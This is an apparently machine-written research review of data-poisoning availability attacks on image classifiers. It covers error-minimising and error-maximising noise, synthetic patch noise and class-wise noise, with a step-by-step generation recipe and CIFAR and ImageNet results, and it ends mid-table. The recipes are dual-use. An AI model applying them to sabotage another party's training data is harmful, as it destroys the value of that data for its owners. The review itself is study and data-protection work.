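# Structured and unstructured synthetic noise in data poisoning attacks on image models

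## Availability attacks and the kinds of noise they use

An availability attack is a form of data poisoning that makes a set of images nearly useless for training a machine-learning model. The attacker adds noise, called a perturbation, to each training image without changing its label. The noise is so faint that the image looks the same to a person. A neural network trained on these images can fit them closely and still fail on unaltered ones, because it has learned to recognise the noise instead of the content.

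Some attackers optimise the noise using their own neural network. Others generate it from a simple random recipe, without a network. These synthetic recipes differ mainly in how they arrange the noise across the image. One picks a new value for every pixel, while another fills each square block of pixels with a single value. The experiments covered in this report use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list, and the results may not carry over to models that generate images.

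*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "unlearnable examples", "perturbative availability poisons", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" as other names for availability attacks. These attacks alter training data to lower a model's accuracy on all clean test images. They differ from two better-known techniques. An adversarial example is an image altered to fool a model that has already been trained. A backdoor attack, unlike an availability attack, plants a trigger in the training data, and the model behaves normally on images without that trigger.

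### Who adds the noise, and what they control

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoner who can alter a victim's training images but does not know the victim's network architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The poisoner aims to make that network's accuracy on clean images as low as possible.

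In most experiments the poisoner alters every training image. This is a strong assumption, and Yu and Sakuma (2025) point out in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that mixing in even 20% clean data considerably weakens existing attacks. The assumption is more realistic for someone who owns the data than for an intruder. Fowl and colleagues, for example, describe a social media company that perturbs all its users' pictures before displaying them, so that anyone who scrapes the site collects data unsuitable for training.

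Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, start from a weaker position, that of someone who uploads a selfie and does not want a face-recognition company to train on it. That person can change their own pictures once, before the upload, and has no access to the rest of the training set or to the training itself. (Their main experiments still perturb the whole training set.)

The same noise is sabotage when an outsider adds it to someone's data and protection when the owner adds it. The field now leans towards calling it protection. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, follow the convention of calling adding the noise defence and undoing it attack, though they acknowledge that the method can also be used for malicious or anti-competitive ends. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, reverse the older usage by calling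 the owner the "protector" and the unauthorised trainer the "adversary". They also stress that the owner is at an inherent disadvantage, because the owner commits to the noise at release and the other side can then compress, filter or restore the images at leisure. "Poisoner" and "victim" are more convenient for comparing recipes because they fit any motive.

### The objective, and noise made by optimisation

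The poisoner's problem has two levels, one nested inside the other:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The poisoner adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each of the $n$ training images $x_i$, which have labels $y_i$. $F$ is the victim's network, $\theta$ is its weights, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction gets worse. In the right-hand part of the formula, which is ordinary training, the victim looks for the weights that give the lowest total loss on the perturbed images. Those weights depend on the noise, so they are written $\theta(\delta)$. In the left-hand part, the poisoner chooses $\delta$ so that a network with those weights has the highest expected loss on clean images $x$ and labels $y$ from the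 distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, which limits the size of each $\delta_i$ to keep the noise inconspicuous.

Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network, because each update to $\delta$ would require the poisoner to run the victim's whole training procedure and then backpropagate through all of it. Practical methods instead solve an easier problem using a surrogate, a network the poisoner trains as a stand-in for the victim's.

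Huang and colleagues make *error-minimising* noise. They train the surrogate for a few steps, then adjust the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss on that image, and repeat until the surrogate makes almost no errors. Each adjustment moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the noise to the budget. The idea is that a network has nothing to learn from an image whose loss is already near zero.

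*Error-maximising* noise instead raises a network's loss on each training image. Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean images, freeze it, and compute the noise against it in 250 small steps. They argue that the noise disrupts training because it adds features of other classes, such as those of a ship to a picture labelled "frog", so that training on it resembles training on wrong labels. In support of this, networks learned nearly as well as from clean data when the poisoned images were given the labels that the frozen network predicted for them. Huang and colleagues had earlier tried error-maximising noise with only 20 steps and a different perturbation for each image, and found that it did not prevent learning.

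Both groups tested on CIFAR-10, the standard small benchmark in this field, with 50,000 colour training images of 32×32 pixels in ten equally sized classes, so random guessing scores 10%. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, reaches about 94% accuracy after training on the clean set. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 19.93% with error-minimising noise. Fowl and colleagues reduced it to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. This fits their account, since a network that has learned the wrong associations will pick the correct class less often than chance.

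### Synthetic noise

Generating synthetic noise requires no surrogate model or gradients. The poisoner needs only the size of the images, their labels and a random number generator. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, compared generation times for CIFAR-10 on a server with one graphics processor. Error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds and error-maximising noise about 4,100, while their synthetic noise took under 3 seconds and did not use the graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues now class such methods as "structured shortcuts", separate from methods that optimise against a loss.

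Noise of either origin can be class-wise or sample-wise. *Class-wise* noise adds the same perturbation to every image of a class, so the poisoned image is $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$ and CIFAR-10 needs only ten perturbations. *Sample-wise* noise adds a different perturbation to every image, so the poisoned image is $x_i + \delta_i$ and CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 perturbations, one for each training image.

Random noise has very different effects depending on whether it is generated per image or per class. When Fowl and colleagues gave each image its own random noise, unrelated to the label, ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy. Random noise shared by a class can reduce the same network's accuracy to about 10%, according to earlier results reviewed in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022). Shared noise predicts the label perfectly, so a network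 can lower its training loss by learning the noise instead of the image content.

Shared noise is also easy to remove. Averaging all the images of a class reveals the common pattern, and anyone with a single leaked original can recover the pattern by subtracting that original from its poisoned copy. Sample-wise noise avoids both weaknesses, and it can still indicate the label if the poisoner draws it from a different distribution for each class. Yu and colleagues do this by scattering random points around a separate centre for each class and turning each point into a noise image.

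The other choice is how to arrange the values in space. *Per-pixel* noise has a value at each pixel drawn independently of its neighbours. *Patch* noise is constant within square blocks. The two grids below contain the same sixteen numbers, for one colour channel of a tiny image:

```
per-pixel noise            patch noise, 2×2 blocks

+6  +2  −5  −3             +6  +6  −3  −3
−3  +6  +2  −5             +6  +6  −3  −3
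+2  −5  −3  +6             −5  −5  +2  +2
−5  −3  +2  +6             −5  −5  +2  +2
```

*Spatial correlation* is the tendency of nearby pixels to have similar values. One way to measure it here is to multiply each number by its neighbour to the right and by its neighbour below, average the 24 products, and divide by the average squared value, which is 18.5 in both grids. The result is −0.07 for the left grid and 0.38 for the right. Larger blocks raise it further. In a 32×32 image made of 8×8 blocks, 28 of the 31 pairs of side-by-side pixels in each row lie inside a single block and have identical values. The poisoner can rearrange the noise this way without changing its largest value or its total amount.

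### Linear separability and shortcuts

A set of perturbations is *linearly separable* if a linear classifier can assign each of them to its class. The classifier has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class, and it assigns a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the class with the highest score $w_k \cdot \delta_i + b_k$. Yu and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the perturbations alone from several optimised attacks on CIFAR-10. The classifiers correctly classified 100% of the error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% of the error-maximising noise, while a linear classifier correctly classified 49.9% of the clean images. The optimised attacks have different objectives, but all of those tested produce patterns far simpler than the images they are added to.

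Yu and colleagues conclude that the noise acts as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the labels during training but is absent or useless on clean test images. In their example of a natural shortcut, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to rely on the grass and then fail to recognize a cow somewhere else. A poisoner deliberately adds a shortcut to the training images in the form of almost invisible noise.

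However, linear separability alone cannot settle the question about patches, because it does not depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of every perturbation in the same way, and the classifier's weights to match, leaves every score unchanged. Patch noise and its scrambled version are therefore equally separable. If one poisons a network better than the other, the cause must be how the network processes neighbouring pixels or what happens to the images during training.

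During training, the images go through *standard augmentation*. Each time an image is used, the software pads it with a border (commonly four pixels wide), crops it back to its original size at a random position, and flips the result horizontally half of the time. The noise shifts and flips with the image, so a perturbation rarely appears in exactly the same place twice.

### Reading the accuracy figures

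An availability attack succeeds when the trained network has low accuracy on clean test images, but that accuracy rises and falls during training. *Final* accuracy is the value when training ends, and *peak* accuracy is the best value at any epoch, or pass through the training set. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on their own version of Fowl and colleagues' noise. Accuracy peaked at 57.3% at epoch 8 and finished at 8.15%. A victim needs no special knowledge of the attack to stop early, because practitioners routinely set some images aside and keep whichever version of the network does best on them. If those images are clean, peak accuracy is the fairer measure of what the poisoner has achieved, though many papers report only final accuracy.

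Budgets are a second obstacle to comparison. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 budget caps the length of the whole perturbation, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If every one of them changes by an amount $c$, the length is $\sqrt{3072}\,c$, or about $55.4\,c$. This puts the common budgets on one scale:

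| Budget | Used by | Greatest ℓ2 length | Typical change at that length, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±8/255 on each value | Huang and colleagues; Fowl and colleagues | 1.74 | 8 |
| ℓ2 radius √3072 × 6/255 | Yu and colleagues | 1.30 | 6 |
| ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for autoregressive noise | 1.00 | 4.6 |

"Typical" here means the root mean square over all the values. Noise at the full ±8/255 has three times the squared length of noise of length 1.0.

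Attacks with the same budget can add different amounts of noise. Huang and colleagues draw their random noise uniformly from the range between −8/255 and +8/255, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.00. Noise that sits at one extreme or the other at every pixel has length 1.74 under the same cap. An ℓ2 budget also lets the poisoner concentrate most of the noise in a few pixels and change those a great deal.

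Differences of this size affect the results. When Fowl and colleagues halved their cap from 8/255 to 4/255, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 40.14%. At length 1.0, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 16.84% for error-maximising noise in two comparisons and 26.94% in a third, where the figures for error-maximising and error-minimising noise appear to be swapped. Training length and network also vary between papers. A gap of a few points between two recipes is therefore meaningful only if a single study tested both with the same budget, network and augmentation, and reported the same kind of accuracy for each.

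## Random points enlarged into patches or reshaped directly into images

Yu and colleagues compared patch noise with reshaped noise, using the same random generator for both. Reshaped noise is a random vector with one entry per pixel value, folded into an image without enlarging the entries into blocks. Networks trained on patch noise failed on clean images, while networks trained on reshaped noise still classified them well. This is direct evidence that the design of synthetic noise matters, but the two designs differ in more than spatial arrangement, and those other differences could explain part of the gap.

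### What the optimised attacks have in common

Before designing their own noise, Yu and colleagues looked for a feature that optimised attacks share. They fitted linear classifiers to five attacks on CIFAR-10 and repeated each fit with a small two-layer network. The table gives the percentage each classifier fitted correctly.

| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
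| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NTGA noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising noise, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Error-maximising noise, targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |

DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the noise. NTGA (neural tangent generalization attacks) uses a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Error-maximising noise pushes an image away from its own class if untargeted, or towards a chosen wrong class if targeted.

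These are training accuracies, but the linear classifier is unlikely to have reached them by memorising, because it fitted only half of the clean images. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the simple patterns came from the surrogate networks, whose standard activation function, ReLU, makes them piecewise linear. They replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth function, and generated the noise again. A linear classifier still fitted 100% of the error-minimising and targeted noise and 92.7% of the untargeted noise.

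So effective poisoning noise tends to be linearly separable. To test whether linear separability is enough to make noise effective, Yu and colleagues generated random noise that was separable by design and had no connection to any network or image.

### How to generate patch noise

Their recipe adapts a method that Isabelle Guyon published in 2003 for generating artificial classification problems. For a 32×32 image and blocks of 8×8 pixels, it works like this:

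1. Divide 32 by 8 and add 1, which gives 5 blocks per side and 25 blocks in total. Each perturbation therefore starts as a list of 25 numbers.
2. Give each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube. A corner is a list of 25 numbers, each either $+c$ or $-c$, and there are about 33.6 million corners to choose from.
3. For each image, draw 25 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution.
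4. Multiply this list by a 25×25 matrix of random entries. Each class has its own matrix, so the 25 numbers vary together in a way that differs between classes.
5. Add the corner of the image's class.
6. Copy each of the 25 numbers 64 times to fill an 8×8 block, arrange the blocks in a 5×5 grid, and crop the resulting 40×40 picture to 32×32.
7. Scale the result to the ℓ2 budget and add it to the image.

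Suppose $c$ is 10 and the corner for "frog" has +10 in one block. If the random part there is −2.3 for one frog image, all 64 pixels of the block get 7.7. If it is +1.5 for another, they get 11.5. After scaling to the budget of $\sqrt{3072}\times 6/255$, these become changes of roughly +4.4/255 and +6.6/255, so the block gets lighter in both images but by different amounts.

Any two classes are linearly separable if the corners are far enough apart compared with the random part. Yu and colleagues require only that the sides of the hypercube be "reasonably large" and do not give a length.

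### How well patch noise works

Yu and colleagues tested four networks on four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the ImageNet subset is the first 100 classes of a large photograph collection. Each cell lists two clean test accuracies, the first after training on clean images and the second after training on images with patch noise.

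| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.4 → 18.1 | 96.2 → 8.0 | 96.4 → 7.8 | 96.7 → 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 28.3 | 94.7 → 13.5 | 94.8 → 14.9 | 95.0 → 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5 → 10.9 | 74.8 → 9.0 | 75.2 → 8.4 | 76.5 → 7.6 |
| ImageNet subset | 79.1 → 10.7 | 79.7 → 11.0 | 82.4 → 10.8 | 82.9 → 14.7 |

Accuracy fell steeply in every case, but not always to the level of random guessing. On the two datasets with 100 classes, the networks reached between 7.6% and 14.7%, compared with 1% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 reached 28.3%, about twice the accuracy of the other networks.

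With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the result for patch noise was 13.5%, compared with 6.25% for error-maximising noise, 19.93% for error-minimising noise, 28.77% for DeepConfuse and 33.29% for NTGA. The noise limits differed, though. Patch noise had a smaller maximum length than error-minimising and error-maximising noise, but no cap on the change to any single pixel.

Accuracy stayed low throughout training in Yu and colleagues' curves, so stopping early would not have helped the victim. Measurements in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) suggest that this is because the network starts relying on patch noise almost at once. The paper trained ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 and compared the gradients from clean images with those from their poisoned copies. A gradient gives the direction in which training changes the network's weights, so a cosine similarity of 1 means that clean and poisoned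 images would change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. For patch noise, the similarity dropped from 0.695 before training to 0.205 after one epoch, and stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 from the second epoch on. For autoregressive noise, it was still 0.971 after four epochs.

The same team also replicated the main result. ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data scored 23.92% with standard augmentation and 16.06% without any, compared with 91.45% and 83.93% when trained on clean data. The poisoned score with augmentation is about ten points higher than the original 13.5%, so the attack was less effective. One likely reason is that the team limited the noise to a length of 1.0, which leaves about 59% of the original squared length. Their training schedule also differed.

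Patch noise saves more generation time as the dataset and its images get larger. For the ImageNet subset, Yu and colleagues needed more than 28,000 seconds to make error-minimising noise and more than 30,000 for error-maximising noise, or roughly eight hours each, while patch noise still took under 3 seconds.

#### Poisoning only part of the data

Patch noise can also protect selected classes. When Yu and colleagues poisoned three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, ResNet-18 scored 0.6% on those classes and 94.0% on the other seven.

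Poisoning a share of the images in every class has much less effect. With 90% of all images poisoned, accuracy was 85.7%. A network trained only on the remaining 10% of clean images scored 82.6%, so the 45,000 poisoned images added little, but they did no harm either. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* offers a derivation of this pattern. Let $g_c$ and $g_u$ be the gradients of the average loss on the clean and the poisoned images, $\alpha$ the poisoned fraction, and $\eta$ the step size. One small training step changes the loss $L_c$ on the clean images by

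$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\,\big[\alpha\, g_c\cdot g_u + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2\big].$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, $g_c\cdot g_u$ is zero and only the second term remains. The network then learns from the clean images as if the poisoned ones were absent, but more slowly. The cosine similarities near zero support the assumption of right angles, but the team measured them while training on fully poisoned data, and the formula is for a mix of clean and poisoned data.

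Yu and colleagues tested whether people could use patch noise to protect their own pictures from face recognition. They added the noise to the training images of 50 of the 10,575 identities in the WebFace dataset. The network recognised those 50 people in 13.6% of clean test images, against more than 80% for everyone else. Huang and colleagues had reported about 16% for error-minimising noise in the same scenario, but they needed pictures of 100 other people to generate it, which patch noise does not require.

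### Reshaped noise

Yu and colleagues then skipped the step that turns numbers into blocks. From the same generator, they drew vectors with 3,072 entries, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, and reshaped each vector directly into a 32×32 colour image. They kept the other settings and trained ResNet-18 with standard augmentation on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Clean test accuracy remained high on all three datasets. Yu and colleagues published this result only as training curves, so the exact size of the gap is unclear. They conclude that the blocks are necessary for the noise to survive augmentation. They write that this "may be" because the blocks introduce local correlation, which natural images also have, but they did not test this explanation.

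The experiment does settle one question. Yu and colleagues present linear separability as a sufficient condition for an availability attack to succeed, and they repeat the claim in their conclusion. Reshaped noise comes from the same generator and is linearly separable by design, yet it fails. Separability alone is therefore not sufficient. (Nor is it necessary, since some autoregressive noise works without it.)

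A defender of the claim could reply that the noise must remain separable after augmentation, which affects the two designs very differently. Cropping after four pixels of padding can shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 positions, or 162 with flips. Reshaped noise has unrelated values at neighbouring pixels, so even a one-pixel shift destroys its match with the original pattern. The pattern appears in its original place in only 1 of 162 cases, which is on average less than once per image in 100 epochs. In patch noise, most pixels stay within their original block after a small shift. The average over the 81 positions is about 52%, ignoring the edges of the image.

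On this account, blocks help because they tolerate small shifts, not because they resemble natural images. Training on reshaped noise without augmentation would be a simple test. If the noise then worked, shifts would be the likely cause of its failure with augmentation. Yu and colleagues did not report such a test, and the 2026 replication covered only patch noise.

### The number of random values

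Leaving out the blocks also increased the number of random numbers used to make each perturbation from 25 to 3,072, which matters because of the matrix in step 4. Yu and colleagues do not calculate the effect, but the published recipe gives enough detail to do so.

Before scaling, each entry of a perturbation is the sum of a shared part, which is the same for every image of the class, and a random part, which differs between images. The shared part is $+c$ or $-c$, so its square is $c^2$. The random part is a sum of $m$ products, where $m$ is the number of entries, and each product multiplies a standard normal number by a matrix entry. If the matrix entries are uniform between −1 and 1, their average square is 1/3, and the random part has an average square of $m/3$. The fraction of the noise's total energy (its squared length) that all images of a class share is then

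$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+m/3}.$$

Only the random part grows with $m$. Every perturbation is finally scaled to the same length, so a larger random part shrinks the shared pattern that identifies the class.

*What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), an earlier, anonymous version of the study, confirms that the matrix entries range from −1 to 1. The source code of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library with its own version of Guyon's generator, also confirms this range.

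The value of $c$ is uncertain. Scikit-learn's default of 1 is too small to separate the classes cleanly, as shown below, so the table uses three larger values.

The number of colour channels in the noise is also uncertain. The recipe describes 25 numbers per perturbation, which would give all three channels the same noise. But in the 2026 replication, converting the images to greyscale restored accuracy to 82.79%. Greyscale conversion would preserve noise that was equal in all channels, so the code that the team ran probably produced coloured blocks, which would require 75 numbers per perturbation.

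| $c$ | Grey blocks, $m=25$ | Coloured blocks, $m=75$ | Reshaped noise, $m=3{,}072$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 92% | 80% | 9% |
| 20 | 98% | 94% | 28% |

With $c=10$, images of a class share 80% to 92% of the energy in patch noise but only 9% in reshaped noise. In pixel values, the shared pattern's typical size is about 5.4/255 to 5.8/255 in patch noise and 1.8/255 in reshaped noise. Fowl and colleagues' attack lost much of its strength when they halved its budget, so reducing the shared pattern to a third of its size could matter a great deal.

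None of this affects linear separability. Two random corners differ in about half of their entries, so the distance from a corner to the midpoint between them is $c\sqrt{m/2}$. Along the line that joins the corners, the random part has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m/3}$. The ratio of the two is $c\sqrt{3/2}$, or about $1.22c$, and $m$ has cancelled out. With $c=10$, a typical perturbation is some 12 standard deviations away from the boundary between two classes, whether it has 25 entries or 3,072. (With $c=1$ the distance is only 1.22 standard deviations, and about one perturbation in nine would fall on the wrong side.)

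A linear classifier can perfectly separate reshaped noise even when the noise's shared pattern is faint, because it adds up weak evidence from all 3,072 entries. The shared parts reinforce one another in the sum, and the random parts largely cancel. This works only if every entry stays in the same position. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods, and augmentation moves the noise around, so the network may be unable to combine the evidence this way.

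The high shared fraction also weakens the protection that sample-wise noise is meant to provide if an original image leaks. If someone subtracts the leaked image's perturbation from another image of the same class, the only noise left is the difference between the two random parts. With $c=10$, this subtraction removes about 85% of the noise energy for grey blocks and 60% for coloured ones.

#### Separating the two explanations

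A fair test of spatial arrangement would keep the shared fraction constant. One way is to enlarge the hypercube for reshaped noise to $c\approx 111$ in 3,072 dimensions, which would match the 92% shared fraction of grey blocks. A simpler way is to generate patch noise and then scramble the pixels of every perturbation in the same order, which removes the blocks and changes nothing else. Yu and colleagues ran neither test.

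Some of the evidence favours an explanation based on how much of the noise's energy is common to a class. Random per-pixel noise shared by a whole class has all of its energy in common and no spatial correlation, yet it can reduce accuracy to about 10%. A lack of spatial correlation therefore cannot by itself explain why reshaped noise fails.

In contrast, the ImageNet result suggests that blocks may make noise effective even when its shared pattern is faint. If Yu and colleagues trained on images of 224×224 pixels, the usual size, their recipe uses a 29×29 grid of blocks, which requires 841 numbers for grey noise and 2,523 for coloured noise. With $c=10$, the shared fraction is 26% for grey noise and 11% for coloured noise. The coloured figure is almost as low as the 9% of the reshaped noise that failed on CIFAR-10, yet patch noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.7% to 11.0%.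 The comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because it depends on the assumed image size, colour and $c$, and because larger images contain many more pixels over which a network can detect a pattern.

### Noise made with a linear classifier

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* asks how far linear patterns can go when they come from the data instead of a random generator. Its method uses a surrogate, but only a linear one, with a list of 3,072 weights for each class and no constants. The team first trains this classifier, $f$, on the clean images. They then adjust the noise $\delta$ for each image $x$ with label $y$ in 30 small steps, to minimise

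$$0.9\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+0.1\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,u\big).$$

The first term, the usual classification loss, is small when the linear classifier assigns the noise alone to class $y$. The second term measures how far the classifier's prediction for the altered image is from $u$, an equal probability for every class. It is small when the image retains little that a linear classifier could use. The team clips $\delta$ to ±8/255 and publishes $x-\delta$. Subtracting a regular pattern leaves as regular a signal as adding it, so a network can learn to link the negative of the pattern to the class.

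The noise for CIFAR-10 took about 41 seconds to generate, compared with 2.5 seconds for patch noise and 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise on the same equipment. With standard augmentation, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, and from 66.00% to 2.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last two results are much closer to chance than those Yu and colleagues got with patch noise. Results varied between networks. ResNet-50 still reached 20.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and MobileNet-V2 still reached 28.48% on SVHN.

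In the team's own comparison on CIFAR-10, patch noise gave 23.92%, about 11 points more than the new method. Part of that gap may come from the different noise budgets, since a limit of ±8/255 allows up to three times the squared length of the patch noise in that comparison.

These results show that a poisoner does not need a deep network to make strong optimised noise. They do not establish that separability is sufficient, because the noise has other properties too. Training changes the classifier's weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. Neighbouring pixels in those images tend to have similar values, so the weights, and the noise based on them, are likely to be spatially correlated.

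The team also found that networks trained on the noise learned to predict labels from it, largely ignoring the underlying image. They added perturbations from the training set to unrelated images and counted how often each network predicted the perturbation's class. The network trained on the team's own noise did so for 96% of the images, and the one trained on patch noise for 94%.

#### Do poisoned networks become more linear?

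As a broader explanation, the team proposes that availability attacks work by making a deep network behave like a linear one, which is too simple to learn the content of images. To measure linearity, they used the fast gradient sign method, an adversarial attack that changes every pixel by one step in the direction that raises the loss. A single step works best when the loss changes at a steady rate, as it does in a linear model, so they took a larger drop in accuracy under this attack as a sign of greater linearity.

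A fully poisoned network already has almost no accuracy to lose, so they poisoned half of the training images and compared the resulting network with one trained on only the clean half. Under steps of 2/255, the half-poisoned network lost 67.6 points of accuracy and the clean one lost 49.5, a difference of about 18 points. The difference was 16 points for patch noise, and the half-poisoned network lost more accuracy than the clean one for all eight kinds of noise they tested.

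The pattern is consistent, but the measure is indirect. A network that has learned to detect faint noise will also react strongly to other faint changes, whether or not it has become more linear, and the experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations. Autoregressive noise also gave an extra drop of 18 points, although its effect does not come from linear separability.

#### The method without training

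In a variant that bears directly on the failure of reshaped noise, the team repeated their method with an untrained linear classifier, whose weights were still random. These weights have no spatial correlation, and the noise has no obvious way to acquire much of it. The dominant first term of the formula does not involve the image, so it should push all images of a class towards nearly the same pattern. The result should resemble per-pixel noise with a high shared fraction.

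With random rotations added to standard augmentation, this noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.99%, compared with 18.15% for the trained version and 92.05% for clean images. Noise without blocks can therefore cause most of the drop in accuracy, even under stronger augmentation than the kind that made reshaped noise ineffective. The trained version's advantage of about ten points may come from spatial correlation or from the second term of the formula, which can hide image content only if the classifier has learned something about the images. Reshaped noise lacked both the blocks of Yu and colleagues' patches and a strong pattern common to the class, so its failure alone does not show which of the two it needed.

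## Independent random noise on every pixel, shared by a class

The simplest unstructured poison is class-wise per-pixel noise. Like the reshaped noise that failed, it has no spatial correlation, but every image in a class carries the same pattern. It can reduce the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to about chance, but the effect often vanishes when the network, dataset, amount of noise or training settings change.

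### One pattern per image or one per class

Huang and colleagues used random noise as a baseline for their error-minimising noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, with uniform noise drawn separately for each image in one test and once per class in another. They published the results only as curves. In their paper on autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues put the accuracies from this and similar experiments at about 90% for per-image noise and about 10% for per-class noise.

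Only the class-wise noise indicates an image's label, so a network can fit the whole training set by recognising ten patterns. To use the sample-wise noise, it would have to memorise 50,000 patterns separately, which would not help it with any other image.

Two experiments confirm that networks learn the patterns. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained a network on images with class-wise random noise. It correctly classified 100% of held-out images that carried the noise but only 10.46% of clean ones, so a victim who validates on poisoned images gets no warning. Huang and colleagues added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images. The network predicted that wrong class roughly three quarters of the time when at least 80% of its training images had carried the noise.

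### How a linear classifier finds the pattern

Zhu and colleagues also proved that this noise can make the poisoned images themselves linearly separable, and not just the perturbations. Suppose that each class $k$ has a pattern $v_k$ with $d$ entries, each $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. The classifier uses the patterns as its weights. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the score for class $k$ is

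$$v_k\cdot(x+v_y)=v_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot v_y.$$

For the correct class, the last term is $v_y\cdot v_y=d\epsilon^2$, because every product is positive. For a wrong class, the products have random signs and largely cancel. The same happens in $v_k\cdot x$, whose typical size is at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$ when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The signal is therefore at least $\epsilon\sqrt d$ times as large as the typical interference from the image. This factor is the ℓ2 length of the noise. It is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ±8/255 and grows with the size of the image.

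For $N$ images and $C$ classes, the theorem puts the probability that this classifier makes no mistakes at

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

or higher. For CIFAR-10 at ±8/255 the expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. With the same number of images and classes, $d$ would have to exceed about 250,000, which corresponds to colour images of roughly 290×290 pixels. The bound is loose, though. When Zhu and colleagues tried the classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10, it got 49,963 of the 50,000 training images right.

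A companion theorem covers noise made of uniform regions, with the number of regions replacing $d$ in the exponents. Its guarantee is weaker because fewer independent signs cancel less reliably. If linear separability determined how well noise poisons a network, per-pixel noise should work at least as well as patches.

Zhu and colleagues note that random cropping and flipping can easily destroy the linear separability of poisoned images. Class-wise per-pixel noise still poisons ResNet-18 under this standard augmentation, even though after a one-pixel shift it matches its original pattern no better than reshaped noise does. Sensitivity to shifts therefore cannot be the only reason reshaped noise failed.

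Repetition may be the deciding factor. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so over 100 epochs a network is trained on each of the 162 shifted and flipped versions of a pattern about 3,100 times. A convolutional filter can also respond to a small piece of the pattern wherever it appears in the image. Reshaped noise repeats its shared pattern equally often, but that pattern is probably much fainter.

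### Results on other networks and datasets

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested class-wise per-pixel noise much more widely, again as a baseline. They drew the values from a normal distribution, scaled each pattern to an ℓ2 length of 1.0, and trained for 100 epochs with standard augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the seven networks reached these accuracies on clean test images:

| Network | Accuracy (%) |
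|---|---|
| DenseNet | 9.96 |
| GoogLeNet | 12.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 18.45 |
| MobileNet | 46.61 |
| ViT | 74.47 |
| VGG-19 | 81.98 |
| EfficientNet | 86.89 |

The noise ruined three networks, damaged one and left three fairly accurate. Reliance on convolution cannot explain the split, because VGG-19 and EfficientNet are convolutional and resisted the noise even better than ViT, a vision transformer that cuts the image into small tiles and does not rely on convolution in the way the others do. The paper offers no explanation. It also gives no clean accuracy for most of these networks, so it is unclear whether the noise lowered the accuracy of VGG-19 and EfficientNet by a few points or many.

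With ResNet-18 on four datasets, the results split just as sharply. STL-10 contains 96×96 photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images per class | Clean data (%) | Class-wise per-pixel noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | about 7,300 on average | 96.40 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.62 | 18.45 |
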